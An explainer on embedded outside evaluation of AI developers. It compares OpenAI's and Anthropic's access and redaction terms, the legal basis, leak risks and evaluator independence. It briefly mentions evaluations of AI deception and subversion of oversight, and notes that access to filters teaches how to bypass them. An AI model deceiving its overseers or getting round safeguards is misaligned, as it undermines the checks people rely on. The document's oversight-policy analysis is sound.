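The November agreements give evaluators less than employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes some of the practical differences. Apollo Research can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work.

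These limits matter because evaluators don't know in advance what they need to ask about. An evaluator with a fixed list of contacts may never hear a worrying remark that a member of staff could overhear and follow up the same day.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. But Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. (Korbak was one of three safety employees who lost their jobs at OpenAI in the autumn, so he is not a neutral observer.)

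Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome, with credible partners and valuable questions, but doesn't fulfil the September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. It is still a large improvement on 2025. Apollo Research has gone from less than a week with one finished model to four months with training data and checkpoints, though at a different company. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

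### What other developers have done

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

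METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, relays the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

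| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for access | Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and documents |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about them | Whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The redactions differ considerably. OpenAI's category could cover most of the evidence in a report, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. How much is redacted depends largely on how often OpenAI uses the category.

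Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, among others. The results of the September statements by Musk, Hassabis and Nadella are less clear. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot keeps an evaluator's questions secret from Google, which is different from letting the evaluator work among its staff.

### Whether US law requires any of this

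Developers admit outside evaluators voluntarily, although the EU can compel access to a model. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, required large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but as enacted it did not require developers to admit any.

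It is uncertain whether another US law in force in December 2026 goes further. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September, mentions recent state laws, federal bills and executive action that aim to formalise outside assessment. Some of these proposals concern audits of particular uses, and others would have independent organisations certify models. A developer required to obtain a certificate would not necessarily have to let outside evaluators work in its offices.

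If a company isn't obliged to give outside evaluators access, it can narrow that access when an agreement ends, or not renew the agreement. Evaluators can't prevent this, though they can report it.

### Leaks, cost and delay

Developers have good reasons to be careful about how much access they give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, knowledge that would help attackers if it leaked. Evaluators can sometimes work out details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities alone. Someone who evaluates several companies may accidentally carry one company's methods to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack.

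Most of these risks have familiar remedies. De facto white-box access keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Companies can issue accounts that expire automatically, give evaluators only the files they need, and log what each evaluator opens. Banks and drug manufacturers already show inspectors sensitive documents in supervised rooms. On-site work makes such controls easier, and GovAI argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security than remote testing.

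The company also already accepts the risk of a leak from many employees with similar access, and six embedded evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements add little to it. Stolen weights would be far more damaging than a leaked document, but hardly any of the work in the November agreements seems to require a copy of them.

Security controls that require evaluators to work on a company laptop may let the developer see which transcripts they open and which phrases they search for. If the developer knows what they suspect, it can prepare its answers. An agreement should therefore specify who may read the logs of evaluators' activity, and when.

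Evaluations also take up busy staff's time and can interfere with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and having one staff member coordinate the work. Continuous assessment, as GovAI recommends, would reduce delays because evaluators would already know the model when its release approached. It would not remove the problem, because a company that never waits for its evaluators may release a model before they have finished examining it.

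### Evaluators who depend on the company

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays it or if it hopes to work with the developer again. Refusing payment removes only the first reason. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI, but it expects to build a larger programme of embedded evaluations, which requires developers to keep inviting it.

The letter calls for funding that continues even if an evaluator offends a company. Nobody has set this up yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity, which could train many evaluators. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and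 governments use AI. If much of that AI comes from Anthropic, the partnership would conflict with the letter's first condition.

All developers could pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing the evaluators. Until such a fund exists, disclosure is the main protection. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. Readers can then discount a report if the company controlled too much of the assessment.

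Using several evaluators also makes a problem less likely to be missed. If two evaluators each have a 40% chance of missing a problem and work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But if the company gives them the same selection of transcripts and the problem isn't in it, both will miss it. OpenAI's four outside evaluators look at different questions, so they mostly don't check one another's work. The METR and Apollo Research assessments come closest to doing so, because both examine what happened in training.

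### Harms in everyday services

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools, which it thinks was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

A version of this criticism applies to OpenAI's agreements. They cover deception, subversion, monitoring and other questions about alignment and safeguards, which are good reasons to give evaluators inside access because hardly anyone could study them from outside. But the agreements do nothing for an applicant whom the CV screener rejects because of a career gap, and employers might wrongly take a favourable report to mean that "independent evaluators" had approved the model for hiring.

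The letter's signatories, including Miranda Bogen of the Center, accept part of this. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, and want evaluators for a range of risks. Transluce also works on child safety, and Anthropic expects the evaluations to benefit from Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

Embedded evaluators are poorly placed to find most faults in a hiring service because they can't see the recruitment firm's instructions, the employer's criteria or the recruiters' decisions. They could still help by testing the model on CVs with and without career gaps, looking in the training data for the cause of any difference in its responses, and publishing the results. Every firm that builds a screener on that model would then know what to test for in its own product.
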